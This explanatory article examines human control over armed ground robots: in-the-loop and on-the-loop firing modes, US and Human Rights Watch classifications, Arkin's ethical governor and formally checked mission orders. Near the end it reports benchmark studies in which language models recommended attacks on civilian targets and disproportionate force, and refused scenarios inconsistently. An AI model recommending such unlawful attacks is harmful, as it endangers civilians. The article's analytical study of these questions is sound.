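# Supervised autonomy in armed ground robots: what the human operator still decides

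## What does "supervised autonomy" mean for an armed robot?

An armed ground robot is an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), either a conventional vehicle or a legged machine, that carries a weapon. The weapon usually sits on a remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras that someone aims and fires from elsewhere. Some robots do only what an operator commands by joystick. Others can steer themselves along a route, pick out people and vehicles in the camera picture, or keep the gun pointed at a moving object. Engineers often describe robots of this second kind as having "supervised autonomy", meaning that the robot carries out some tasks by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

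The term "supervised autonomy" doesn't specify which tasks the robot performs on its own, and that matters a great deal when the robot has a gun. Suppose two robots watch the same road at night. On each, the software detects a man with a rifle and draws a box around him on the operator's screen. The first robot fires only if the operator presses a button, while the second fires five seconds later unless the operator presses a button. A sales brochure could fairly describe either robot as supervised, but if the operator is looking at something else, only the second robot kills the man.

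In most writing on the subject, a human is "in the loop" if the robot needs the operator's approval to fire, and "on the loop" if it can fire unless the operator stops it. The human is "out of the loop" if nobody can stop the weapon once it is running. For the first two arrangements, the terms "approval before firing" and "veto" are plainer and harder to mix up.

### The steps of an attack

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. They compare a toaster with a land mine. Both work through a simple switch and run without a human once somebody has set them, but their tasks are so different that calling both "autonomous" is no help. They also point out that people use "autonomy" for a machine's complexity as well as for its relationship to a human controller, and that these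 vary independently. A robot with very sophisticated vision software may still need a person to approve every shot, while a mine with almost no machinery can detonate without anyone's approval.

So the useful thing is to break an attack into steps and ask who does each one. Scharre and Horowitz list about ten tasks, from acquiring a potential target to detonation. For a robot with a gun, a slightly different list of eight will do:

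- **Search:** sweep the sensors over an area.
- **Detect:** notice that something is there.
- **Identify:** work out what it is, for instance a soldier or a farmer.
- **Select:** decide to attack this particular object or person.
- **Aim:** point the weapon and keep it on the target.
- **Fire:** release the shot or burst.
- **Stop:** break off, before the first round or during the attack.
- **Assess:** look at the result and judge whether the attack is over.

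In military usage, "engaging" a target means attacking it once someone or something has selected it. The table shows the typical division of labour, though real weapons combine elements from different columns.

| Step | Teleoperation | Approval before firing | Veto | No supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Detect | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
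| Identify | Person | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Aim | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Person | Machine, only after a yes | Machine, unless a person says no | Machine |
| Stop | Person | Person | Person, if there is time | Machine, at preset limits |
| Assess | Person | Person | Machine, with a person watching | Machine, or nobody |

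Teleoperation, in the left-hand column, means that a person controls the vehicle's movements and its weapon directly over a radio or cable link. With approval before firing, the robot takes over a lot of the work, but the person still selects the target. Under veto, the robot selects the target too, which is why most of the argument about armed robots concerns the move from approval to veto.

A few of the cells, including "Identify", are more complicated than they look. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot decides whether to attack but has only data from a computer, with no picture of the target. A robot's operator who sees a grainy shape inside a box marked as hostile is in much the same position, because the operator selects the target but relies on the machine's identification of it.

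A human in the loop cannot always stop an attack. Many homing missiles cannot be recalled after launch, but Scharre and Horowitz still count them as in the loop because a person chose the target. A veto doesn't guarantee that the operator can prevent the first shot either. In 2015, they counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons with a veto mode, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than a person could approve each shot. The operators of those weapons may be unable to intervene before a wrong engagement happens, but they can reliably shut the system down afterwards to prevent another.

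### Where the idea of supervision came from

The engineering idea predates armed ground robots and was not developed for choosing targets. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a report on controlling undersea robots. Sound signals travel slowly through water, so an operator on a ship steering a distant robot by joystick is always reacting to old information. They proposed supervisory control, in which a computer on the robot handles the fast work of sensing and correcting its movements, while a person sends it goals from time to time, watches its reports, and steps in when something looks wrong.

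Sheridan and Verplank describe ten levels of dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 up, it does the job and at most reports afterwards. At level 10, it also decides whether to tell the person.

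Levels 5 and 6 are the two robots on the road. They sit next to each other on the scale, and for a robot turning a valve on the seabed the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. The field that grew out of this work uses "supervisory control" for both. (Level 6 also has a condition attached, the "plenty of time", which tends to disappear when people describe a weapon as having a human on the loop.)

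The loop in the modern phrases comes from this same tradition. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace it to a drawing by Sheridan in which signals run from sensors to a controller to motors, with the human attached through a longer circuit. In a robot that loop physically exists. But they point out that in ordinary speech, "keep me in the loop" means only that someone passes on information, without expecting action in return. They are writing about decision software in fields such as healthcare and finance, where they think the loop metaphor mostly serves to make a product look safe. One of the questions they would ask instead applies directly to weapons: does the machine act unless halted, or does it need a positive instruction?

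Official language can blur whether a human supervisor can stop a system or only watch it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In the older arrangement, as the same text describes it, a human initiates actions. "Monitoring" covers the information half of supervision, but the quoted words don't specify whether the person monitoring can also stop the action, or how quickly. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine concerns targeting in general rather than any particular robot, so it doesn't establish what firing mode a robot uses.

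### How an Army gun engineer used the term

One of the clearer accounts of supervised autonomy for armed ground robots comes from Robert Testa, then technical lead of the Remote Weapons Branch at Picatinny Arsenal, the US Army's weapons laboratory in New Jersey. He spoke to Mobility Engineering for *Killer Robots* some time after November 2013, when his organisation took part in a gunnery experiment with an unmanned vehicle. Testa places supervised autonomy between total human control and the work of researchers who want robots to think for themselves. He says developers like the term because robust, fully autonomous ground robots still needed a lot of development, and because any unmanned ground vehicle must be able to respond to a human operator's commands in certain circumstances.

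That mostly describes driving the vehicle. Testa is much stricter about the weapon. He expects that weapon stations will always need "real-time manned supervision" of where the gun points, which targets it engages, and the moment of the trigger pull, which are the aim, select and fire steps in the table. Supervising a trigger pull in this sense comes close to pulling the trigger. Testa kept real-time teleoperation at the centre of his branch's work, which is also why he cared so much about keeping delays on the video link short.

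He said his engineers could "easily" make existing weapon stations aim and engage on their own. They held back partly because of doctrine and partly because the sensors and processors of the time would give "little or no assurance to what was engaged". Image recognition has improved enormously since then, which weakens the second reason. Doctrine, however, is a choice about what to permit, and better technology does not determine that choice.

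Supervised autonomy can therefore reasonably mean, as Testa uses it, that the machine has some freedom to act while a person keeps control of the gun. Manufacturers don't have to use the phrase in the same way.

### The official US classes

Military organisations need firmer categories than this because they have to issue orders about them. The most relevant orders are rules of engagement, in which a military authority states when, where and against whom force may be used. For example, a unit might be allowed to fire only at people who fire first, or only inside a certain area. These rules mainly affect the selection step, since a soldier who has correctly identified an armed man may still not be allowed to shoot him.

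The best-known set of categories is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. It obliges the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, so the duty falls on persons and not on the machine. The directive defines three classes of weapon:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" which "have been selected by an operator".
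- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion, and also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change does not alter the meaning.

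These classes roughly match the columns of the table. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pairs them in about the same way, with "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones. But the match fails in a couple of places that matter for ground robots.

The first problem is that a semi-autonomous weapon may do more than most people would expect from hearing that a human approves every attack. The Pentagon's definition lets it find, track, identify and prioritize potential targets and decide when to fire, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. So the operator has to approve the target, but not necessarily the shot. If an operator marks a particular truck, and the robot then waits several minutes for a clear line of fire and shoots by itself, the robot appears to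 fit the semi-autonomous class.

The Department of Defense limits "specific target groups" to discrete groups, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class or type does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. For a ground robot, the crew of one machine-gun post would probably count as a specific group, but "anyone with a rifle in this valley" would not. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the definition does not make clear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and this is one of the gaps Just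 Security wanted the update to close.

In the official scheme, a "supervised" weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that selects its own targets while a person holds a veto. Testa's supervised gun, whose trigger a person controls, would be semi-autonomous at most. The word is therefore used for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, though the distinction determines, among other things, whether a weapon may need special approval from senior officials.

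### Why Human Rights Watch sorts weapons differently

The campaign for a ban on such weapons got its own classification scheme in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), divides robotic weapons into three categories by how much a human takes part. In-the-loop weapons deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force without human input.

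Human Rights Watch and IHRC's briefing paper *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pairs these categories one by one with the Pentagon's. The two sides still disagree, however, over the "fully autonomous weapon", which Human Rights Watch wants to ban. It applies the term to every out-of-the-loop weapon and to any on-the-loop weapon whose human supervision is too limited to make a difference.

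One operator might watch a dozen robots that each fire unless vetoed. The 2013 briefing raises the question of whether an operator with a dozen on-the-loop weapons would satisfy the US standard of human judgment. Under the US definition, each robot is operator-supervised as long as its design lets the operator step in before unacceptable damage occurs. Human Rights Watch would look at how much supervision the operator can really give, and could well conclude that all twelve are fully autonomous.

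A ship's Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon under the US definition because it selects and engages incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches. Human Rights Watch and IHRC prefer to call such guns automatic, because the guns follow a preset sequence in a structured environment, and leave them outside the proposed ban.

In the week the directive came out, the political scientist Charli Carpenter suggested on the blog Duck of Minerva that Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by how far humans select the targets, and the Pentagon by how much power humans have to intervene. This is only half right, because the Pentagon separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the targets, and Human Rights Watch defines its on-the-loop category by the operator's power to override. But Carpenter did notice a difference that the labels conceal, which is that the Pentagon's term "autonomous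 weapon system" covers weapons both with and without an override.

A better explanation may be that the two organisations wanted their categories for different jobs. The Pentagon needed to know which designs to send for review, so its categories depend on what the designers built and intended. Human Rights Watch needed to say what a treaty should forbid, and a ban would achieve little if any manufacturer could escape it by adding a stop button. The drawback of Human Rights Watch's approach is that somebody has to judge when supervision becomes too limited, and neither document gives a threshold.

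### What to ask about a "supervised" robot

Since no label settles the matter, it is better to put a few questions to whoever is describing the robot.

Which steps a machine performs depends on how its users run it as well as on what it can do. Just Security reports that Anduril, an American company, has marketed its Altius flying drone as having an operator "on the loop" because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which means approval before firing. The drone can work either way, depending on settings and orders that an outsider cannot see by looking at the hardware.

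When the operator doesn't respond, a robot that needs his approval holds its fire, while a robot that he can only veto shoots. This happens whatever the reason for his silence. He may agree, but he may also be busy with another robot, be unsure what the screen is showing, or have just pressed the button, with the signal still on its way.

Ground robots often lose contact with their operators because hills block radio signals and enemies jam them. A robot that needs approval for each shot will then hold its fire. A robot that fires unless vetoed can still shoot, because it can't distinguish a lost link from an operator who has chosen not to veto. Designers can prevent this by making the gun work only while a signal keeps arriving over the link, but they have to build in that safeguard deliberately.

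The Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such sentence. Its definitions still cover some of the same ground, because a robot designed to pick new targets after losing its link would count as an autonomous weapon. But they allow a robot to continue attacking a target that its operator chose before the link went down. Ukraine's drones did something close to this in the raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, and the drones could continue after losing the radio signal.

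If a weapon fires unless its operator vetoes it, losing the link ends the supervision. Operators of the older defensive systems sit on the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon and can override it at the hardware if the software goes wrong, a fallback that Scharre and Horowitz considered important. The supervisor of a robot two kilometres away can intervene only by radio.

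## How can a machine be given rules of engagement, and which rules resist it?

If a supervisor can lose the radio link at any moment, it makes sense to put the rules into the robot before it sets off. Soldiers get their rules of engagement in roughly this way, through a briefing and perhaps a printed card, and then apply them without asking headquarters about every person they meet. But a soldier who reads "do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" already has a good idea of what surrendering looks like, while a robot can recognize it only if its programmers have given it a way to do so.

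Two American research projects have published unusually detailed methods for giving a robot rules of engagement. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a filter that sits between a robot's control software and its weapon and blocks attacks that would break a rule. A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School writes the robot's mission orders in a formal language, so that people and software can check them before launch.

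### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policymakers in the first year, design the system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

The abstract of Arkin's original 2007 report, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, recommends four components. One suppresses unethical behaviour after the robot's software has generated it, and another builds ethical limits into the behaviour from the start. A third adjusts the robot after it has done something wrong, as a rough counterpart of guilt, and a fourth advises operators of their own responsibility for deploying it. The suppressing component became the "ethical governor". Arkin named it after the governor that kept James Watt's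 steam engine running within safe bounds.

The governor stores a list of rules. Each rule's record gives its origin and its meaning in plain English, labels it as a prohibition or an obligation, and includes a switch that turns it on or off and a logical statement of when it applies. A prohibition on attacking cultural property, for instance, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. An obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged," requires an attack.

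When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through a sequence of checks:

1. It turns the sensor data, the map and the mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It compares the robot's certainty about what the target is, written $\lambda$, with a threshold $\tau$ that people set before the mission.
3. It goes through the prohibitions. If even one applies, the attack is off.
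4. It goes through the obligations. At least one has to apply.
5. It looks for the way of attacking that would do the least harm to people and buildings nearby, and checks whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

With $f_1, \dots, f_m$ for the prohibitions, $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for the obligations, and $h$ for "the expected harm is acceptable", the whole test is

$$\text{permit} = (\lambda \ge \tau) \wedge \neg(f_1 \vee \dots \vee f_m) \wedge (o_1 \vee \dots \vee o_n) \wedge h$$

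If any part is false, the governor blocks the attack, so a robot with no obligations on its list never fires. This is stricter than most human rules of engagement, which usually tell soldiers when they may shoot and let them decide whether to do so.

The laws of war rarely change, so they sit in a long-term store, while the rules of engagement for a particular mission sit in a short-term one. The on/off switch lets commanders choose which rules of engagement apply to a mission, and the design also uses it to record that an operator has overridden a rule. Changing the long-term set takes a special "two-key" permission, presumably modeled on the two officers who must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile. So an operator has some room to override a mission rule, but shouldn't be able to delete the protection of hospitals on his own. When the governor blocks an attack, it also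 shows the operator which rule the attack would have broken, so that he knows what he would be overriding.

The design is most ambitious in its check on harm. In the law of war, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Arkin's prototype applies this rule with a small table. People rate each target's "military necessity" from 1 to 5, and the table lists the collateral damage allowed at each rating: none at 1, only a low level at 2, up to a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. Arkin's team acknowledged that it made up these values for the demonstration.

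They tested the governor on a simulated aircraft instead of a ground robot. They set the aircraft's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. In one published scenario, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral inside a zone where attacks are allowed. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stops near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rules out every option that would damage either building and selects one that could kill the people in the taxi. The table allowed this because the convoy had a necessity of 2.

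The simulation shows that the logic does what its designers intended when the inputs are right, but it doesn't test the inputs. In both scenarios the aircraft had already identified the enemy with confidence, and it had the cemetery and the hospital on its map. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification in the confusion of war was a major assumption of his research, though he believed that engineers would eventually achieve it. Communications of the ACM reported that it wasn't clear when, "if ever", the Defense Department intended to use the system.

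Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought the debate about machines with some analogue of human moral cognition was science fiction and a distraction. He would require engineers and the military to build machines that work reliably, safely and in line with international law, and to hold off until they can. Despite its name, Arkin's ethical governor is fairly close to this idea, since it does no moral reasoning and only runs a checklist that can block the gun. But Lucas's standard applies to the whole machine, including the cameras and recognition software, which Arkin had to assume would work.

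### Mission orders that people can check before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School group came to the problem from its work on unarmed robot submarines. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how the school's first vehicle, Phoenix, ran its missions in the 1990s by reasoning logically from general rules and facts. This approach worked well at sea, but nobody could prove in advance that a given mission would come out as intended. For the next vehicle, Aries, the researchers switched to a much simpler scheme that let them check a mission by going through every possible outcome.

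In its current form, the scheme treats a mission as a set of goals. One of the group's examples is a submarine that searches an area, takes a water sample, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and goes home. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or because the vehicle is about to violate a constraint, and the orders specify the next goal for each ending. The orders contain no loops, so a mission with five goals and three endings per goal has at most $3^5 = 243$ possible courses, and usually far fewer. A person can trace them on paper, or play the part of the vehicle at a screen and see what the orders make it do.

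Rules of engagement would be written as constraints. These can apply to the whole mission or to one goal, and they can grant a permission, impose a restriction or require a human to step in. The submarine, for instance, must keep its navigation accurate throughout the mission and stay at least 1,000 metres away from any vessel it detects. The researchers insist that a constraint be precise enough to be judged either true or false.

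Before launch, software checks the orders against a formal dictionary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, which the group calls a Mission Execution Ontology. The check catches errors such as contradictions and goals that lead nowhere. It also bars a vehicle from taking on a mission unless the vehicle can recognise every constraint in it. If a commander writes "do not fire on anyone who is surrendering", somebody has to declare on the record that this robot can tell when a person is surrendering, or the software rejects the order.

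That is an advantage over a rule on a card, but the software cannot check whether the declaration is true. If a manufacturer overestimated its robot's ability to handle surrender, the orders would still pass as logically correct. The project's stated aim, on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* page, is to make commanders confident that their systems "will do what they are told to do" and won't do what they are forbidden to do. Checking the orders can provide part of that confidence, but the rest depends on testing the robot.

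### Supervision without a constant link

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, claim that humans can ethically supervise autonomous systems without constant communications by writing limits into the systems' orders. These include no-fly zones, time limits and "permission prerequisites", which are steps the robot may not take until a person agrees.

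How much this claims depends on the permission prerequisites. If every attack needs one, the claim is surely right, and fairly modest. This is approval before firing with long silences in between, since a person has to be reachable only when the robot is about to shoot. If the orders leave the permission out and the link fails, the supervisor's whole contribution was to write the orders. (Whether that still counts as human control is a separate dispute.)

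The group's hardest case supports the modest reading. The 2020 report, which the defence contractor Raytheon paid for and one of its engineers co-wrote, works through four naval missions. In the first three, a robot recovers a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracks a drifting lifeboat, or confronts pirates who are seizing a merchant ship. In the fourth, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the radio and radar signals of a warship. Robots ordered to react immediately would attack it, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. Better orders prevent the attack. At the qualification level they set for this mission, a human confirms whether the ship is friend, foe or neutral, and the robot needs authorisation before it uses lethal force.

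So a person deals with the deception, and the formal orders make sure the robot refers the decision to them. The researchers simulated these missions. They have sent their real submarines to sea with simpler orders of the same family, but the submarines were unarmed and their software had no ethical constraints.

The approach is harder to use on land for two reasons. First, the sea is fairly empty, so a submarine can usually wait for permission without holding anyone up. A ground robot with a jammed radio may have to wait while it is covering an infantry platoon under fire, and its commander will feel some pressure to drop the permission step next time. The checking software would detect that omission only if it had a test for it. Second, orders go out of date. A road that was empty of civilians when the planner drew the permitted zone may be full of refugees by noon, but a robot that has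 had no contact since morning will still have the old zone.

### Which rules a machine can evaluate

Both designs need true-or-false inputs, which are far easier to get from some rules of engagement than from others. The rules can be sorted by what a machine would have to establish before applying them.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What the machine must establish | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
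| Measurable limit | Permitted area, hours, type of weapon | A position, a time, an item on a list | Faulty or jammed instruments |
| Classification | Tank or tractor, rifle or spade | What an object is, from sensor data | Misidentification |
| Judgment | Hostile intent, surrender, wounded fighters, proportionality | What someone means to do, or whether a harm is excessive | No agreed measurement exists |

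Software is good at keeping to measurable limits, and probably better than tired soldiers. A robot won't lose track of the time or cross a boundary because it misread the map. But its instruments can fail, and jamming of satellite navigation is common in war. The orders for the Naval Postgraduate School's submarine sensibly make accurate navigation a constraint, so the vehicle must break off its current goal if it loses track of its position.

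Classification rules are different because the software gets a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use a road in a week and 20 of them carry rifles. If the software correctly flags 95% of the people with rifles and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 19 armed people and 49 unarmed ones. Most of the people it flags are unarmed because so few people on the road carry rifles. Raising Arkin's threshold $\tau$ would reduce the false alarms but miss more armed people. Someone has to set that threshold, and in doing so decides how many unarmed people to put at risk for each armed person the robot detects.

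Better cameras and training data will improve classification, but it is much less clear that they will help with judgment, which often depends on intent that a camera can't show. Two men can walk towards a checkpoint in exactly the same way, one to attack it and the other to ask for water. Under Arkin's published procedure, the robot treats a target that has surrendered or is wounded as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner. The procedure covers surrender in a single line, with no account of how the robot would recognise it.

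Proportionality is a clearer example of a rule that resists programming, because even someone with perfect information about an attack would have to weigh military gain against civilian deaths, and the two have no common unit. Arkin's software can look up the answer in a table only because people have already done the weighing. Before the aircraft took off, whoever gave the convoy a 2 and whoever decided that a 2 allows low collateral damage had together accepted a risk to people like those in the taxi.

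The other way to give a machine a rule that requires judgment is to replace it with a measurable test. "Surrendering" might become "both hands above the head and no weapon within reach", which software could evaluate fairly well. But this test excludes a wounded man who can't lift his arms, and enemies who learn it can fake surrender to get close to the robot. Human soldiers face the same trick, but they can change their minds about what they are seeing.

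### Three people at a crossing

Take a robot that guards a river crossing at night, under five written rules:

1. Engage only inside the marked area around the crossing.
2. Engage only between 22:00 and 05:00.
3. Engage only people who are carrying weapons.
4. Engage only people who are attacking or clearly about to attack.
5. Do not engage anyone who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight.

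At 23:10 three people walk into the marked area. One carries a long object. Another raises his hands. The third just keeps walking.

| Rule | What the robot has to go on | Who can evaluate the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Area | Its own position and the distance to each person | Software |
| 2. Hours | A clock | Software |
| 3. Weapons | A long shape in a night camera | Software gives a probability, which a person should check |
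| 4. Attack or intent | Three people approaching on foot | A person |
| 5. Surrender or wounds | One pair of raised hands | A person |

Software can evaluate the first two rules with near certainty, and both allow an attack, but neither contains any information about who these people are.

For the third rule, the software might assign an 80% probability that the long object is a rifle, but it could also be a spade, a fishing rod or a crutch. A person looking at the same grainy picture may do no better, so handing the question to the operator doesn't remove the uncertainty. But he can wait until the group comes closer, ask another unit what it sees, or use a loudspeaker if the robot has one. He can also take more time than a sentry could, since only a machine is at risk (unless soldiers behind it depend on it).

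A person has to apply the fourth and fifth rules. Nobody has fired, so the decision depends on what the three intend, and walking towards a crossing at night during a curfew is suspicious but isn't an attack. The man with raised hands might be surrendering, greeting someone, or shielding his eyes from a bright light. If he is surrendering, he may be doing so for all three of them, in which case the one with the rifle is about to put it down. An operator who knew that a local commander had been negotiating a surrender that afternoon would read the scene very differently from one who didn't, but a robot's rule list seldom includes that sort of knowledge.

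The three are walking close together, so a burst aimed at one could hit the others. The five rules don't cover this risk, but the law of war still requires the attacker to consider it, and that also takes judgment.

In Arkin's governor, a rule's effect would depend heavily on its phrasing. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the statement that triggers it is true. If rule 5 is a prohibition and the robot cannot detect surrender, the statement "this person is surrendering" never appears. Logic systems often treat a missing statement as false, in which case the rule would have no effect. Rule 4 errs in the safer direction because it is a condition that must be met before any attack, so the robot holds its fire if it has no evidence of hostile intent.

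The Naval Postgraduate School's method would probably expose the gap before the robot left. An honest planner can't declare that the robot recognises intent or surrender, so the orders fail the check until the planner adds a step for a person to confirm both. The robot then tracks the three people, reports them and waits. If the operator had only a veto, the robot would have to judge rules 4 and 5 itself before the operator said anything.

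### Do AI models follow the laws of war?

Both designs predate large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An LLM can read a rule in ordinary English along with a description of the scene, so nobody has to translate "surrender" into logic first. Two recent experiments tested whether LLMs follow the laws of war, but neither tested the rules of engagement of a particular unit.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played the parties to the conflict and chose targets over several turns. Drinkall measured how often they picked civilian or dual-use targets and how many civilian casualties they would accept. All three models targeted civilian objects, violating the principle of distinction (the legal duty to attack only military targets) at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

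*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more varied material. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and legal dilemmas built in, such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Nine models recommended a course of action. The compliance score is the share of these dilemmas in which the recommendation stayed within the law.

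| Model | Legal constraints it identified | Compliance | Scenarios it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
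| Llama 3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The first two columns of figures rise and fall together. Li and colleagues infer that models break the law mostly because they fail to recognise that it applies, and much less often because they recognise it and go ahead anyway. If so, they have the same weakness as the older designs, in which the logic is easy but recognising that the man in front of the robot falls under rule 5 is hard. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Without knowing how often each kind of dilemma came up, we can't tell from these shares whether proportionality is the hardest rule for machines.

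Refusing to answer was a poor sign of legal caution. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its answers were less legally compliant. All the commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region. Li and colleagues describe the violence in those scenarios as equally serious.

The exact scores deserve some caution because the AI models that judged the answers were also taking the test. Three experts in military law wrote the marking scheme, but GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 applied it by majority vote, and they came first, second and fourth. Li and colleagues may simply have chosen strong models as judges, but an independent panel would have been more convincing. Judge bias is less likely to explain the large gap between big and small models.

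The test conditions were also easier than those a robot would meet. In the main test, the models read a complete written account of the situation, so they didn't have to work out from a night camera whether a long shape was a rifle. The questions were about how a commander should conduct an operation, not about whether to shoot one man at a crossing. Even under these conditions, a compliance rate of 92% means 8 unlawful recommendations for every 100 legal tests. If that rate carried over to a robot that met ten such situations a night, it would get at least one wrong on about half of nights or more.

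A robot that has lost its link can't consult a large model in a distant data centre, so it would need one small enough to carry. To simulate this, Li and colleagues ran the three smallest models on a gaming laptop. The researchers considered 5 seconds a realistic limit for a decision in combat, but at full precision the models took about 30. Compressing the models by storing each of their internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut this to about 17 to 20 seconds, but they still met the limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Compliance also fell sharply, with the compressed Llama 3.2-3B staying within the law 7.5% of the time.

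## What did operators decide in the armed ground robots fielded or tested before the war in Ukraine?

Because five seconds is a long time on a ship under missile attack, navies decades ago installed guns that pick out incoming missiles and shoot at them without human approval. The crews can only veto the firing, which makes these guns a useful comparison for armed robots on land.

### Guns that fire unless someone stops them

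The best known is the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980. It combines a radar with a 20 mm gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute, and in 2013 the US Navy had it on 145 ships, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. About 25 navies use it.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how the Phalanx ship's gun selects targets. Its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx fires only at objects that are heading for the ship within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. These checks all use measurable limits, the easiest kind of rule for a machine to apply. But guns of this type rarely carry the equipment that recognises a friendly aircraft by its radio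 reply, so a friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at a speed within that range could qualify as a target.

A commander decides when to switch such a weapon on and can stop it at any time. Many air defence weapons also let the crew choose whether the weapon needs their approval to fire or fires unless they veto it. SIPRI found too little public information to compare the rules of engagement for different systems, but it assumes that last-ditch guns like Phalanx normally fire unless vetoed. Crews on ships with the larger Aegis combat system use its fully automatic mode only against anti-ship cruise missiles.

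The usual justification is lack of time. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the gun can hit it only in the last 1,500 metres. The gun then has five seconds, and a second missile may be coming from another direction. That pressure helps explain why Scharre and Horowitz, in their survey for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found at least 30 countries with such weapons in service or development. (SIPRI's count of 89 countries is for a broader category that includes semi-automatic air defences.)

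Lack of time doesn't fully justify this, because a soldier facing a gunman is short of time too. The veto was also tolerable because the guns shoot at missiles, rockets and aircraft and don't search for people. They protect a ship, vehicle or base whose crew is on the spot and can shut the gun down by hand. On the open sea, few harmless objects fly straight at a ship at the speed of a missile.

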